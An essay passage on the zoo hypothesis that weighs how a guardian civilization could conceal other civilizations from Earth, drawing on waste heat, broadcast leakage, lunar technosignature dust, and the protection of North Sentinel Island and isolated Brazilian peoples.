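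The geometry is right, but what is visible depends on the telescope. An Earth-like planet whose inhabitants used 500 times as much power as humanity does would give off about 8% more heat than it would from absorbed sunlight alone. Astronomers today could not measure that difference from 1,000 light-years away. His argument is stronger against keepers who have already built Dyson spheres, or against a quarantine that has to last until humans have much better instruments.

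How much the old light matters also depends on the age of the rule. If the keepers hid their light 100 million years ago, the last of what they had already emitted, from anywhere in the Galaxy, passed Earth within about 100,000 years, long before there were astronomers to see it. A recent rule, such as the short quarantine based on Wandel's idea, would leave much more old light for us to detect, and Centauri Dreams' *Galactic 'Nature Preserves' over Deep Time* (2024) acknowledges that the problem of detection would remain. If keepers 1,000 light-years away hid their light when they first picked up our broadcasts, their older light would keep arriving until 2,000 years after those broadcasts began.

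New civilizations would keep breaching the quarantine, but seldom close enough to Earth to matter. A young civilization can't follow a rule it hasn't heard of, and its early broadcasts will keep travelling after it learns the rule. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (de Magalhães, 2015) cites estimates that others could detect Earth's broadcasts from 25 to 100 light-years away. Even if a new civilization arose in the Galaxy every year, as in Crawford's optimistic case, one would arise within 100 light-years of Earth only about once in 7 million years. A guardian could probably accept that risk over a million years, but not over a billion.

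The guardian could not hide civilizations in other galaxies. Astronomers see a galaxy 100 million light-years away as it was 100 million years ago, and no order from the Milky Way could have reached it by then. If Wright and colleagues had found Dyson spheres in one of the galaxies they searched, humans would have learned that other civilizations exist even though every civilization in the Milky Way had kept the rule. The discovery would not have exposed the guardian, but it would have made people wonder why their own galaxy looked so empty.

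### Living planets and drifting grains

Crawford says that the living worlds where hidden civilizations evolved would also be hard to hide. Oxygen and methane in a planet's air can reveal life from far away. Earth has shown such signs for more than 2 billion years, according to de Magalhães, so the keepers can't easily hide Earth from potential trespassers either. Crawford thinks a single habitable planet could in principle produce dozens of technological species over a billion years. If telescopes found many planets with rich biospheres and none with technology, that would be a little suspicious. But it could also mean that complex life rarely leads to technology, so the clue would probably fail at the recognition step.

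Debris might be more decisive. Crawford's specks of alloy are called Arkhipov particles, after Alexey Arkhipov, who in the 1990s disputed a claim that advanced spacefarers would leave little waste. Some could come from civilizations that died out long before a quarantine began, so no agreement among living civilizations could stop them.

*Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (Pinault, Lacki and colleagues, 2026) works out what a search of the Moon could show. Interstellar gas slows small grains, and collisions with atoms wear them away, but tough grains about 0.3 microns in radius could still travel thousands of light-years over 100 million to a billion years. The Sun's radiation and magnetic environment deflect many of them, and most of the rest arrive too fast to survive. A small fraction would hit the Moon slowly enough to remain at least partly intact. The Moon has no air to slow them, but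 it has been collecting dust for about 4 billion years and, unlike Earth, has no weather or life to destroy that dust.

Pinault and colleagues propose using computer vision to pick out unusual grains from lunar soil and then testing them in a laboratory. They do not claim that anyone has found an artificial grain. Finding none in one cubic metre of soil would rule out that Sun-like stars have typically released more than about a tenth of an Earth mass (roughly the mass of Mars) of durable artificial dust.

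A result like that would constrain only civilizations that released huge amounts of debris, in a Galaxy where civilizations have been common. In Crawford's optimistic case, about one star in ten has had a civilization at some time, so each would have had to grind up about one Earth mass to reach the same average. If only one star in a million had ever had one, each would have had to release 100,000 Earth masses, far more than all the planets of the Solar System contain. If the limit tightened in proportion to the volume of soil searched, searching 1,000 cubic metres would lower it to a ten-thousandth of an Earth mass per star.

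Each grain is almost certain to go unnoticed, but the grains still threaten a guardian's quarantine because there could be an enormous number of them, and they remain on the Moon to be found. The guardian could intercept a spacecraft, but it could hardly sift the Moon's surface without leaving tracks. It might prefer to let humans find a grain, since a fragment from a civilization that died a billion years ago would not show that anyone is guarding Earth today.

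### North Sentinel Island

No human government has tried to keep a population unaware that outsiders exist, but some have tried to leave one alone. The Sentinelese of North Sentinel Island, in India's Andaman Islands, have consistently rejected contact, according to Dole's *Inside North Sentinel Island* (2026). They shoot arrows at outsiders, so they know outsiders exist. Their case is therefore a test of non-interference under a single authority, but not of concealment.

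An Indian regulation of 1956 protects the islanders, and the authorities forbid anyone to come within five nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) of the shore. The government made exceptions for its own anthropologists, who visited by boat from 1967 with gifts such as coconuts. In 1991 some islanders took coconuts from their hands. India ended these visits in the 1990s, partly because the islanders may have little immunity to common diseases, and now watches from a distance.

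In November 2018 John Allen Chau, a 26-year-old American missionary, paid local fishermen to take him to the island illegally. The islanders shot at him, but he came back. They killed him soon afterwards, and the fishermen saw them dragging his body along the beach. Police arrested seven people who had helped him. They also approached the island to look for the body, but anthropologists and campaigners warned that recovering it could endanger both sides. The authorities gave up, recognizing that a recovery could cause a worse breach than Chau's.

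In March 2025 another American, Mykhailo Polyakov, reached the island alone in an inflatable boat. He blew a whistle offshore for about an hour, but nobody appeared. He then landed for about five minutes, left a coconut and a can of Diet Coke, and filmed his visit. Police arrested him two days later, after fishermen had seen him returning.

The patrols stopped neither Chau nor Polyakov, yet the islanders remain isolated. One authority preserved most of what it wanted without universal compliance, which supports the case for containment. But the islanders did much of the containment themselves. They drove Chau off and then killed him, while Polyakov failed to meet anyone. The people in a hidden quarantine couldn't defend it this way, because they wouldn't know there was anyone to keep out.

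Accidents as well as defectors have breached the island's quarantine. In 1981 a cargo ship, the *Primrose*, ran aground on its reef, and the islanders took iron from the wreck for their tools and weapons. In 2006 they killed two fishermen whose boat had drifted ashore, apparently while the men slept.

This record covers only a few decades. Since India ended its official visits, outsiders have landed at least three times, in 2006, 2018 and 2025, or about once every ten years. At that rate there would be 100,000 landings in a million years, and each would need at least a 99.9993% chance of being contained to give even odds of avoiding a disaster. An interstellar guardian would have far better patrols than India's, but it would also have to conceal every landing.

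Brazil also tries to keep outsiders away from isolated peoples, but over a much larger area. Its Indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, once sent expeditions to win these peoples over with gifts, and diseases that followed contact killed many of them. The government contacted the Panará in 1973, and two years later only 79 were alive. In 1987 FUNAI adopted a policy of no contact unless a people's survival is at risk. It now identifies where isolated groups live, restricts entry to their land and posts staff along some of the routes in. Loggers, miners and missionaries still get through, because the forest is too large to patrol completely.

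The Panará's losses show why it can be harder to contain interference than to contain news. A government can arrest an intruder and confiscate his film, but it can't recall a virus that has begun to spread. Brazil can sometimes limit the damage. In 2014 members of an isolated group left the forest near the Peruvian border and approached a village in the state of Acre. They soon caught a respiratory infection, and a government medical team treated them until they recovered. They said that outsiders had attacked their people, probably on the Peruvian side, where Brazil's rule did not apply. The group ended its own isolation, without any intruder breaking Brazil's policy to reach it, because it needed help and knew that people outside might give it.
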